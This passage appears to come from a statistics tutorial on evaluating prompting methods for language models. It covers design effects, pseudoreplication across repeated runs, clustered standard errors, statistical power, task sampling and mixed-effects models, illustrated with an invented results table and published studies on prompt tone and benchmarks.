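mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The overall mean is the sum of k independent totals divided by n = km. Its variance is therefore k times this expression divided by n², which simplifies to

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

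The first factor is the usual variance of a mean. The second is the **design effect**, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, which leaves the variance unchanged, and rises to m when ρ is 1, where each cluster counts as a single observation.

In the invented table, each task is a cluster of four cells. An analyst can estimate ρ by comparing the scatter between tasks with the scatter within them:

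ρ = (MS<sub>between</sub> − MS<sub>within</sub>) / (MS<sub>between</sub> + (m − 1) MS<sub>within</sub>)

MS<sub>between</sub> is m times the variance of the task means, or 4 × 16.3 = 65.2. MS<sub>within</sub> is the average variance of the cells within a task, which is 1.47. This gives ρ = 0.92 and a design effect of 1 + 3 × 0.92, or about 3.8, so the 20 cells carry about as much information as 5.3 independent cells.

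Testing a hundred models on the same five tasks would provide hardly more evidence about new tasks than testing four does, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, which here is 5/0.92, or 5.4.

Even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. If 1,000 questions from one benchmark have a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 11 and the questions provide about as much information as 91 independent ones.

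The same formula gives a rough check on the comparison by Preet and colleagues, which covered eight models on each of ten datasets. They don't report the correlation between different models' gains on the same dataset. For prompt repetition, their p-value of 0.017 implies a t of about 2.4, and a ρ of only 0.07 would raise the p-value above 0.05. The five instructions to reason have t-values of at least 5.3. With a ρ of 0.5, a t of 5.3 would fall to 2.5, which still gives a p-value of about 0.03 with ten datasets. The evidence for the gains from reasoning is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the loss from repetition.

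### Ten runs of fifty questions

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested the effect of politeness on ChatGPT-4o with 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history. They wrote each question in five tones by changing the phrase in front of it. A very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", a very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and the neutral version had no extra phrase. The model answered all the questions ten times in each tone. They then compared the tones with t-tests, using each run as one observation.

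In *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the experiment in February 2026. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| Tone | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

In 2025, accuracy rose steadily as prompts became ruder, and eight of the ten pairs of tones differed significantly. Very polite prompts scored below neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.0024) but above them in 2026 (p = 0.023, Cohen's d = 1.11). The gap between very rude and very polite prompts shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4.

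Each of the 50 questions is worth two points, so both differences between very polite and neutral prompts amount to less than one question. They are significant because scores varied so little between runs. In 2025, scores for very polite prompts ranged from 80% to 82%, so an average of 80.8% means that six runs had 40 right answers and four had 41. Nine of the neutral runs had 41 right answers and one had 42. The d of 1.11 in 2026 is large for the same reason, as it is a gain of 1.8 points divided by a standard deviation between runs of only about 1.6 points.

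The 2025 paper describes its tests as paired, but four of its p-values, including the 0.0024, match an unpaired t-test on scores reconstructed in this way. The difference is not important here, because the third run in one tone has no natural link to the third run in another, so pairing runs has none of the benefits of pairing questions.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the effect of the very polite tone relative to neutral changed by 3.2 points between the two experiments, which is about four standard errors. Something shared by all the runs within each experiment probably differed between the two. For example, OpenAI may have updated the model without changing its name. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that companies do this without notice and cites a study that found substantial changes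 in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. The ten runs in each experiment would then also form a cluster, and neither p-value accounts for variation between occasions.

The 2025 paper used a test across runs, with the null hypothesis that tone made no difference to accuracy on its 50 questions. The results are good evidence against that hypothesis. They show that, at that time, the wording changed the average score that ChatGPT-4o would reach on those questions over many runs. But the test can't support a general claim about polite and rude prompts, because it doesn't account for the choice of questions. Dobariya and Kumar list the small question set as a limitation.

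Extra runs can make the p-value as small as a researcher likes, because two wordings will almost never have exactly the same expected score on a fixed set of questions. Suppose the true gap on the 50 questions is 0.3 points and the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected t is about 0.5 with 10 runs, but 4.7 with 1,000. The additional runs measure the gap on the same 50 questions more precisely but provide no information about other questions. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, makes a similar point about psychological studies that treat a model's repeated responses as if they came from different people, which inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. Biologists and psychologists call this mistake pseudoreplication.

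### A gain of 1.3 points with a d<sub>z</sub> of 1.61

The 2026 paper also used a larger set of 570 questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. It added sycophantic and threatening tones, with prefixes such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.4% with neutral prompts and 90.7% with threats, a gain of 1.3 points, or about seven and a half questions. Across ten runs, the gain had a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.9 points, a corrected p-value of 0.004 and a d_z of 1.61, which would be twice Cohen's cutoff for a large effect.

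The paper doesn't report a question-level test for this comparison, but a simplified case shows how much the unit of analysis matters. Suppose the model's answers were deterministic and threats gave a net gain of eight questions. McNemar's exact test would be significant only if results differed between the two tones on at most 12 of the 570 questions (ten in favour of threats and two against). When Kübler and colleagues reran a model, 1.3% of results flipped, which would be about seven questions here.

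Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave practically identical answers in every run, so the standard deviation between runs was zero and a t-test would have required dividing by zero. Dobariya and Kumar switched to McNemar's test on individual questions for this model. Its accuracy fell significantly with sycophantic prompts (by 10.4 points), threats (6.7) and very rude prompts (3.9). Polite prompts raised it by 2.1 points, which was not significant. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the run-level test had found a significant gain of 0.5 points from the same polite prompts. This smaller gain was significant because the run-level test ignored the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

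On the original 50 questions, Flash Lite scored 84% with neutral prompts and 92% with very rude ones, and the paper calls its sensitivity to tone "strong". The gap is four questions. Even if Flash Lite answered no question correctly with only the neutral prompt, McNemar's test would give p = 0.125.

Threats significantly changed the accuracy of all four models on the 570 questions, by −2.1 points for ChatGPT-4o, −6.7 for Flash Lite, +1.3 for Flash and −11.1 for ChatGPT-5-nano. When each model counts as one observation, the mean change is −4.6 points (t(3) = −1.71, p ≈ 0.19). The effect on a fifth model is therefore still very uncertain, even though all four individual results are highly significant.

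### Run noise and question noise

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that these tests treat differently. Prediction noise comes from randomness in a model's answers, data noise comes from the choice of questions, and the total variance is the sum of their variances. The spread between runs measures only prediction noise. The paper gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Their scores would never change between runs, but if the first model can correctly answer half of all such questions, its score on a fresh set of 100 would have a standard deviation of five questions. A lead of two is therefore weak evidence that the second model is better. Data noise can be ignored only if the goal is to do well on those exact questions, as in a driving test with a published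 list of questions.

Repeated runs are still worthwhile as part of a question-level analysis. When the paper compared pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two closely related coding models, it was about a sixth. In that case, averaging 36 answers per question would reduce prediction noise to the level of data noise, and the total standard error would fall to about a quarter of the original standard error from prediction noise.

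In Miller's worked example, luck accounts for two-thirds of the variance, so sampling more answers per question can reduce the variance by at most two-thirds. Four answers per question reduce it by half, and ten reduce it by 60%. An analyst who treated the ten answers as if they came from different questions would calculate a 90% reduction and get a standard error half as large as it should be.

To avoid this, an analyst can average the runs for each question under each prompt, subtract one average from the other, and test the differences across questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025), another study of politeness, used this method. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects, with three of the tones from the 2025 experiment and ten runs per question.

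Four of the 54 comparisons within single subjects were significant, and about 2.7 would be expected if tone made no difference. (A few of the published intervals are not centred on their estimates, but those four are.) The strongest result came from the three humanities subjects combined, where Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones (95% interval 0.7 to 3.1). That difference would remain significant after correcting for the 18 comparisons that combined subjects. It runs opposite to the 2025 result for ChatGPT-4o, which did best with very rude prompts.

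The intervals from Cai and colleagues also suggest how uncertain the original experiment was. When they compared very polite with neutral prompts on GPT-4o mini, the margins of error ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 points, depending on the subject and the number of questions. Rescaled to 50 questions, these margins would be roughly three to six points. The models and questions were different, so this is only a guide, but the differences of 1.4 and 1.8 points between very polite and neutral prompts would both be well within these margins.

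### Questions that share a passage

Averaging over runs makes each question one observation, but the questions may still depend on each other. A reading test often has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends a **clustered standard error**, which for the difference between two prompts is

SE<sub>clustered</sub> = (1/n) √( Σ<sub>c</sub> ( Σ<sub>i in c</sub> (d<sub>i</sub> − d̄) )² )

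where d<sub>i</sub> is the difference on question i, d̄ is the mean difference and c is a cluster, such as a passage. The analyst adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster, squares the totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel before the squaring. If they rise and fall together, the totals are large and so is the standard error.

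Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the accuracy of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column below uses the square of the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error as the design effect.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 1,030 |
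| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information about one model's accuracy. This is because DROP has about 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has between three and four, and its scores within a passage are more strongly correlated. The two datasets could compare quite differently when measuring the gain from a prompt, because pairing removes any difficulty that a passage causes equally under both conditions.

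The formula works for other clusters too. If the 20 cells of the invented table are the observations and the tasks are the clusters, the totals are 25.6, 5.6, −6.4, −10.4 and −14.4, and the standard error is 1.61. Multiplying by √(5/4), a common correction for the number of clusters, gives 1.81, the same standard error as in the test on task means. Having only five tasks causes further problems that this correction doesn't solve.

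### Forty-eight pairs from four questions

A study can deal with one source of dependence and leave others in place. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) examined six models' advice on quitting smoking. They wrote introductions for 12 personas, such as a 16-year-old student and a 40-year-old lung specialist, and combined each with four questions: how to quit, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant. They ran every combination five times with no special instructions and five times with a prompt that asked for the same core medical facts for every user.

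They scored each answer by how many of seven kinds of fact it contained. Because repetitions are not independent, they averaged the five scores for each combination before running a paired t-test. That left 48 pairs per model instead of 240. If the five repetitions had been identical, counting them separately would have multiplied t by about 2.2 without adding any information.

But the 48 pairs come from only four questions, and the effect of the prompt varied between them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the prompt added 0.77 facts on average, with a d of 0.59, which corresponds to a t of 4.1 and a p-value of about 0.0002. The published averages imply these changes for each question:

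| Question | Change in number of facts |
|---|---|
| How to quit | +0.75 |
| With gummies | +1.43 |
| With a necklace | +1.90 |
| While pregnant | −1.00 |

With the four questions as the unit of analysis, t(3) is 1.2 and the p-value is about 0.31. The averages imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.76 among the 12 pairs that share a question, so the 48 pairs provide roughly as much evidence about new questions as five independent pairs would.

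The loss on the pregnancy question was partly intended, because the prompt told the models not to recommend nicotine replacement or prescription drugs to pregnant users. Yousefi and colleagues therefore left that question out of their main comparison of facts, but they included it in their table of significance tests. Scores rose on all three of the other questions, by a mean of 1.36 facts. The p-value for this gain is about 0.06 when each question counts as one observation.

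The pairs also share personas. GPT-5.5 mentioned prescription drugs in 22% of its answers to teenagers without the prompt and in 83% with it. For the three older groups, the rate fell by between 1 and 10 points. The average change across all four groups, a rise of 11 points, was not significant despite the very large effect for teenagers. A mixed-effects model can include differences between age groups and between questions, whereas averaging over either would hide them.

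Yousefi and colleagues call the study exploratory and describe its results scenario by scenario. Their tests are a reasonable guide to whether the prompt had an effect for these personas and questions. To find out whether it would work for other questions about smoking, researchers would mainly need to test more questions.

### How closely models are related

When models are the unit of analysis, the t-test assumes that each model is drawn independently from some population of models. Two copies of the same model would violate this assumption, and many published models are closely related.

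Kübler and colleagues compared versions of the same models on thousands of questions, so their results can be used to measure this. The accuracy of two versions and the share of questions on which their results differ determine the correlation between their right/wrong scores. The first three rows below are for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions, and the fourth is for the same-size model without that training.

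| Compared with the original | Share of results that differ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, run again | 1.3% | 0.97 |
| Lightly compressed version | 4.5% | 0.91 |
| Heavily compressed version | 12.6% | 0.74 |
| Version with parts removed and then retrained | 21.0% | 0.51 |

A study that counted the original and the lightly compressed version as two models would have little more than one.

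Scores from models without a common ancestor are not independent either. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's scores. If the two models are equally accurate, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. Two models that each get half the questions wrong would then both be wrong on about 37.5% of them, compared with 25% if their errors were independent. Part of the correlation exists because some questions are harder for every model. The paper speculates that its results are consistent because the models are trained on similar data with similar methods.

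These figures describe scores, but a test of a prompting method uses gains. If the same questions are hard for two models under both prompts, subtracting one prompt's scores from the other's removes that shared difficulty. The t-test on models is unreliable if related models respond to the new prompt in the same way.

The smoking study provides some evidence on this because it included two models each from Anthropic and Google. The prompt made answers longer for both of Anthropic's models, by 55 and 151 words, and shorter for both of Google's, by 662 and 525 words. For length, the six models therefore gave closer to four independent results than six. But the number of facts changed by +0.43 and +1.41 for Anthropic's models and by −0.13 and +0.77 for Google's, so models from the same developer differed about as much as models from different ones. The contrast within one family was even sharper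 in the politeness experiment, where threats raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered that of Flash Lite.

A shared developer is therefore an imperfect guide to dependence. A researcher can check how much it matters by averaging within families and repeating the test. Suppose Models A and B in the invented table came from the same developer. The three family averages would be 2.4, 3.6 and 2.0 points, with a mean of 2.7. The t would fall from 6.79 to 5.5, and the p-value would rise from 0.007 to about 0.03, mostly because the test would have two degrees of freedom instead of three.

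## Few tasks and few models

Averaging the cells that share a task removes the dependence among them but leaves only one observation per task, so the invented table has five. With so few observations, a gain has to be large and consistent to be significant. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so it is larger when n is small, and the t-distribution has thicker tails at low degrees of freedom, which raises the critical value of t. Since d_z = t/√n, the smallest d_z that reaches p < 0.05 is the critical t divided by √n.

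| Tasks | Critical t | Smallest significant d_z |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |

The five task means in the invented table have a standard deviation of 4.04 points, so the mean gain would have had to exceed 5.0 points to be significant, and it was only 2.6. With four models, a gain is significant only if d_z is at least 1.59. The invented table reaches that threshold only because its models gained similar amounts.

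Tests based on ranks or signs have a further limit. If the two prompts are equivalent, each task is equally likely to show a gain or a loss, so five tasks have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The most extreme result is a gain on all five. A two-sided test also counts the opposite pattern, which gives p = 2/32 = 0.0625. A Wilcoxon test on five tasks therefore can't reach the 0.05 threshold, however large the gains are. Six tasks have 64 patterns, so six gains out of six give p = 0.031. The sign test and the permutation test have the same minimum. (Demšar's table of critical values counts five wins out of five as significant, which matches a normal approximation that puts the threshold at 4.7 wins.)

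The t-test has no such minimum. Gains of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 points on five tasks give a p-value of about 0.0001. The p-value can be this small because the test assumes that gains follow a normal distribution, but five values are too few to check this assumption. In the invented table, the t-test on the task means gives p = 0.22, while a permutation test on the same five numbers gives p = 0.375.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

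The minimum detectable effect is the true effect at which a study reaches a chosen power, usually 80%. It is larger than the smallest significant effect, because a true effect of that size produces a significant result only about half the time.

| Tasks | Minimum detectable d_z (80% power) | Power if the true d_z is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.26 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.68 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.66 | 56% |
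| 34 | 0.50 | 81% |

A true d_z of 0.5 therefore needs 34 tasks. Leviathan and colleagues used seven benchmarks, and Preet and colleagues used ten.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, calculated d across tasks for pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards, and the leaderboard averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. Detecting an effect of 0.23 would take about 150 tasks, though differences between prompts may be more or less consistent than differences between models.

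Three of the leaderboards come from TabArena, which compares models that make predictions from tables of data. Two of them have almost the same average d (0.33 and 0.32), but one has 30 datasets and the other has eight. A Wilcoxon test found a significant difference for 44% of the pairs of models on the larger leaderboard and 7% on the smaller one. Low power would produce a gap like this, but the two leaderboards also use different measures of error, so the number of datasets may not be the only cause.

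Low power also exaggerates the effects that do reach significance. Suppose a prompt's true average gain is 2 points and the gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 4, so the true d_z is 0.5. About 14% of studies with five tasks would find a significant difference. Each of these would report a d_z of at least 1.24 in absolute value, two and a half times the true value, and their average gain would be about 4 points. Roughly one in 70 of them would find a significant loss. If journals and readers notice only the significant studies, the published record will show about twice the true gain.

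### Power in published evaluations

Language researchers took up the problem before prompting became common. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated minimum detectable effects for GLUE, a collection of language tests. On its smallest test set, with 147 items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by 5.3 points for the comparison to have 80% power. Papers that claimed an improvement on that set reported an average gain of 1.7 points. Two sets of about 1,800 items each were also too small for the gains papers typically reported on them, while the larger sets were adequate. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had adequate power.

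Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation. The researcher assumes a true effect and realistic variation, generates thousands of artificial datasets, and runs the planned test on each. The estimated power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant effect in the right direction. For a table of prompting results, the simulation can include variation between tasks, models and questions, which no simple formula covers well. The assumed effect should come from earlier data, and Card and colleagues warn against using the effect observed in the experiment itself. A significant result is also no evidence that a study had high power.

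Recent evaluations have similar problems:

- **Safety tests.** *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the power of eight sets of prompts to detect a halving of a 1% rate of harmful answers. It ranged from 15% to 59%. Reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test.
- **Coding.** Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems under two prompts, five times each. They estimate that this design would miss effects of the prompt below about 5 percentage points at 80% power.
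- **Simulated survey respondents.** *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a minimum detectable d of 0.28 for a paired t-test with 100 pairs, rising to about 0.5 after correction for many comparisons. Changing a simulated respondent's gender had an effect of only 0.12, which the paper treats as an indication of direction and no more.
- **Compressed models.** *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of compressed models with the originals routinely have too little power, and asks researchers to state the minimum detectable effect.

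Using few models causes the same problem as using few tasks. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for a ceiling effect, in which results near the top of a scale have little room to rise, by calculating a correlation across six models. The correlation was −0.16, with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to 0.70, which the paper rightly calls inconclusive. It advises future studies to use at least 15 to 20 models, but it estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29.

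### More questions or more tasks

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ between two conditions on one benchmark:

n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/K<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/K<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

The two z-values add up to 2.80 for 80% power at the 0.05 level. ω² is the variance between questions in the true difference, σ² is the variance from luck in single answers under each condition, and K is the number of answers per question. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions with no luck involved. (With the corrected gain from pairing given earlier, a half instead of a third, the answer is about 730.)

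This calculation covers only part of the uncertainty in a claim about new tasks. The variance of the mean gain over T tasks is (τ² + SE²)/T, where τ² is the variance of the true gains between tasks and SE² is the average squared standard error within a task. Adding questions reduces only SE². The next table compares four designs, using the values assumed earlier for the invented table (τ² = 13.3 and SE² = 2.96).

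| Design | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 2,000 questions in total | 1.81 | 5.0 |
| 5 tasks, unlimited questions | 1.63 | 4.5 |
| 10 tasks, 2,000 questions in total | 1.39 | 3.1 |
| 20 tasks, 2,000 questions in total | 1.12 | 2.3 |

Spreading the same total of 2,000 questions over ten tasks helps far more than asking unlimited questions on five tasks, assuming the extra tasks differ from one another as much as the first five do.

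Measured results follow the same pattern. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. One model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each draw used ten variants from each of ten templates. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of problems over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

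Oh found that rankings on MMLU were about as fragile with all 57 subjects as with samples of seven, and attributed this to similarity among the tasks. But independent tasks could give a similar result, because Oh's measures include d and the share of tasks won, which describe how much tasks differ. Adding tasks improves the estimates of these quantities but doesn't make them larger. It does reduce the uncertainty of the average.

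### Leaving out one task at a time

A researcher can check how far a result depends on a single task by removing each in turn and recalculating the mean.

| Task removed | Mean gain on the other four |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.0 |
| Logic | 2.3 |
| Medicine | 3.0 |
| Law | 3.3 |
| Trivia | 3.5 |

With arithmetic excluded, even the t-test on cells gives p of about 0.09 for the remaining 16 cells, compared with 0.007 for all 20. If a paper reported this, readers would ask whether the method helps with anything except arithmetic and perhaps logic.

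Oh extends the check by calculating the smallest share of tasks that must be removed for the leader to lose its lead. In the invented table, removing two of the five tasks, arithmetic and logic, brings the mean gain to zero, so the share is 40%. Oh considers a result fragile if this share is 20% or less, if d is 0.2 or less, or if the leader wins on no more than 60% of tasks. The new prompt has a positive mean on three of the five tasks, exactly 60%, so it fails the last criterion and passes the other two. Among the top 20 models on MMLU, 39% of pairs failed at least one criterion, compared with 75% on the most fragile of the ten leaderboards.

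Leave-one-out checks require no new experiments, so every comparison with few tasks should include one. Papers should report all the recalculated means, because a researcher who reports only one could drop whichever task weakens the preferred result. The check can't show how the methods would compare on kinds of tasks that weren't tested, so a comparison on five arithmetic benchmarks could pass it and still give no information about legal tasks.

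### Are the tasks a sample?

The t-test on task means treats the five tasks as a sample from a larger population. Researchers have debated whether this is right since Clark's 1973 paper on experiments with words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, extended his argument to photographs, stories and other materials that psychologists show to participants. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) showed that a small set of stimuli limits the power a study can reach, however many participants it has. In a prompting study, the tasks correspond to the stimuli and the models to the participants.

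The argument for treating tasks as a sample is that most readers will apply a prompting method to tasks the paper didn't test, and papers that recommend a method rarely limit the advice to their own benchmarks. Suppose a method has no effect on average over all tasks, but helps with some and harms others, with the τ² of 13.3 used above. A researcher picks five tasks and tests the mean gain, allowing only for the choice of questions within each task. The result will be a significant gain or loss about 40% of the time. With ten times as many questions, the figure rises to 77%. More questions make a false general claim more likely because they give a more precise estimate of the mean gain on those five tasks, which differs from zero only because of which tasks were picked. If researchers don't model the choice of tasks, readers will still generalise, but without any margin of error for doing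 so.

The reply is that the tasks are not a random sample. Researchers choose benchmarks because they are well known, free and easy to grade, and there is no list of all language tasks to draw from. A standard error for that population looks rigorous but has no clear meaning. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent public problems from a programming site and dropped one for missing data. They describe the set as a census of one period rather than a random draw. On this view, researchers should report what happened on the tasks they tested and leave generalisation to replication and to an understanding of why the method works. They may also learn more from five deliberately varied tasks than from five random ones. Treating so few tasks as a sample can also hide a real finding. In the invented table, every model gained at least 8 points in arithmetic, but many readers would overlook this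 if they saw a p-value of 0.22 for the average.

The objection about sampling is correct, but it doesn't justify a narrower interval for a broad claim. If researchers tend to pick benchmarks that suit their method, even the wide interval is too optimistic. The fixed-task analysis is sound for claims about the tasks tested, and a report can include both analyses. With the standard errors assumed above, the mean gain of 2.6 points has a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.1 for these five tasks, and from −2.4 to 7.6 for tasks like them. Zhou and colleagues report both kinds of interval for their models. They found that pooling all runs, a common shortcut, gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. When a method has been tested on only two or three datasets, Oh advises wording the claim to cover only those datasets.

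### Benchmarks with few questions

Having too few questions within a single task also causes problems. The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The interval fails most clearly when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. A model that solves none of 30 competition problems gets a standard error of zero, and so a zero-width interval, although it might well solve one of the next 30.

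Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals both worked well for a single score. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, runs from 0% to 11% for zero correct answers out of 30. The Bayesian interval, which treats every accuracy as equally likely before the data are seen, has almost the same upper limit.

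For comparing two conditions on the same questions, the Bayesian method that accounted for the pairing performed best, partly because the simulations drew their accuracies from the same distribution that the analysis assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. They don't give an exact number of questions at which the central limit theorem becomes safe to use, because it depends on the data.

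### Clustered standard errors with few clusters

Clustered standard errors allow for dependence while keeping all the cells or questions in the analysis, but they are too small when there are few clusters. The formula uses each cluster's distance from the observed mean, which always lies closer to the data than the true mean does. For the invented table, with tasks as clusters, it gave 1.61 points instead of 1.81. Analysts often make this worse by using the normal cutoff of 1.96 when five tasks require 2.78. The margin of error is then 3.2 points instead of 5.0. If task means are normal and clusters are of equal size, an analyst who makes both mistakes gets false positives about 25% of the time with three tasks, 15% with five, 10% with ten and 7% with twenty.

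When every task has the same number of cells, a t-test on the task means solves the problem. Unequal clusters need other corrections, and Qiu mentions two. CR2 adjusts the deviations within each cluster to remove the downward bias. The wild cluster bootstrap repeatedly flips the signs of all the deviations in a cluster together and compares the observed t with the resulting t values. With five clusters there are only 32 ways to flip the signs, so its p-values are as coarse as those of the permutation test. Both corrections help, but they still rely on the few clusters present to estimate variation between clusters.

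Qiu found that an ordinary cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, is unreliable with few clusters. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, coverage was 82% with four projects, 53% with two and 0% with one.

Qiu proposes estimating the intraclass correlation from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier systems' results, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. For the ten templates, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2, and coverage rose to 93%. The correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Qiu also cautions that a correlation estimated for one model may not suit another. A prompting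 study would need the correlation among gains rather than scores. Researchers could estimate it from earlier papers that publish results for every cell.

If no outside data exist, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends replacing conventional clustered standard errors with bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses, and reporting the number of clusters. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of how leaderboards overstate the best model's score, similarly repeated its analysis with tasks grouped into 12 software projects on one benchmark and three problem categories on another, and treated the results only as stress tests.

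## Mixed-effects and hierarchical models

A t-test on task means accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but treats the four models as fixed, and a t-test on model means does the reverse. Generalizing to new models on new tasks requires accounting for both kinds of chance at once, which a mixed-effects model can do. It combines fixed effects, the quantities the researcher wants to estimate, with random effects, which represent chance variation from factors such as task and model.

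For the cell differences in the invented table, the model is

D<sub>mt</sub> = μ + a<sub>m</sub> + b<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>mt</sub>

where D<sub>mt</sub> is the gain of model m on task t. The only fixed effect is μ, the average gain over all models and tasks of these kinds. The model effect a<sub>m</sub> is how far model m's gains lie above or below that average on every task, and the task effect b<sub>t</sub> is how far the gains on task t lie above or below it for every model. The residual e<sub>mt</sub> is whatever remains. For Model C in arithmetic, the sample values are 11 = 2.6 + 1.0 + 6.4 + 1.0.

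The analysis assumes that a, b and e are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero, and estimates the variance of each. The effects a and b are crossed random effects because every model attempts every task.

The residual combines any real interaction between model and task with noise. Model C may respond unusually well to the new prompt in arithmetic, or it may have been lucky with the questions. With one difference per cell, no analysis can separate the two. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, leaves out the interaction of model, benchmark and language for this reason. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) warns that the residual of such a model "should not be described as pure repeat noise".

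### Variance components of the invented table

When the table has no missing entries, an analyst can estimate the three variances by hand from mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared distances divided by its degrees of freedom.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 260.8 | 4 | 65.2 | (65.2 − 1.1)/4 = 16.0 |
| Model | 8.8 | 3 | 2.93 | (2.93 − 1.1)/5 = 0.37 |
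| Residual | 13.2 | 12 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The task means would differ a little even if all tasks had the same true gain, because each mean contains residual variation. Each task has four cells, so the expected mean square for tasks is the residual variance plus four times the task variance. Subtracting the residual variance of 1.1 from the mean square for tasks and dividing by 4 gives the task variance. Tasks account for 92% of the total variance, models for 2% and the residual for 6%.

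The variance of the grand mean adds up the three contributions, each divided by the number of draws behind it:

16.0/5 + 0.37/4 + 1.1/20 = 3.35

The standard error is the square root, 1.83 points, so t = 2.6/1.83 = 1.42. Because this standard error combines three mean squares, its degrees of freedom come from an approximation by Satterthwaite:

df = (65.2 + 2.93 − 1.1)² / (65.2²/4 + 2.93²/3 + 1.1²/12) = 4.2

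The p-value is about 0.23, and the 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 7.6 points.

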